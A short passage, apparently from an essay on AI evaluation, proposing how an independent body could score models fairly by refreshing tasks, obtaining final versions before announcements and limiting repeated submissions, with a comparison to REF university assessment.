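The body would have to decide whether to use a standard setup or let developers adapt their own, since a standard one might have put Claude ahead where adapted ones would not. It could publish both kinds of score, as long as every developer had the same chance to adapt its setup. It would also need new tasks from time to time, because developers could train their models for a fixed set. To avoid the usual delay, it would need each model's final version before the announcement.

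The body should also limit how often a developer can submit, or much of the problem with private testing on Arena would return. A university submits to a REF panel only once in each round, and it cannot withdraw a submission after seeing the grades.
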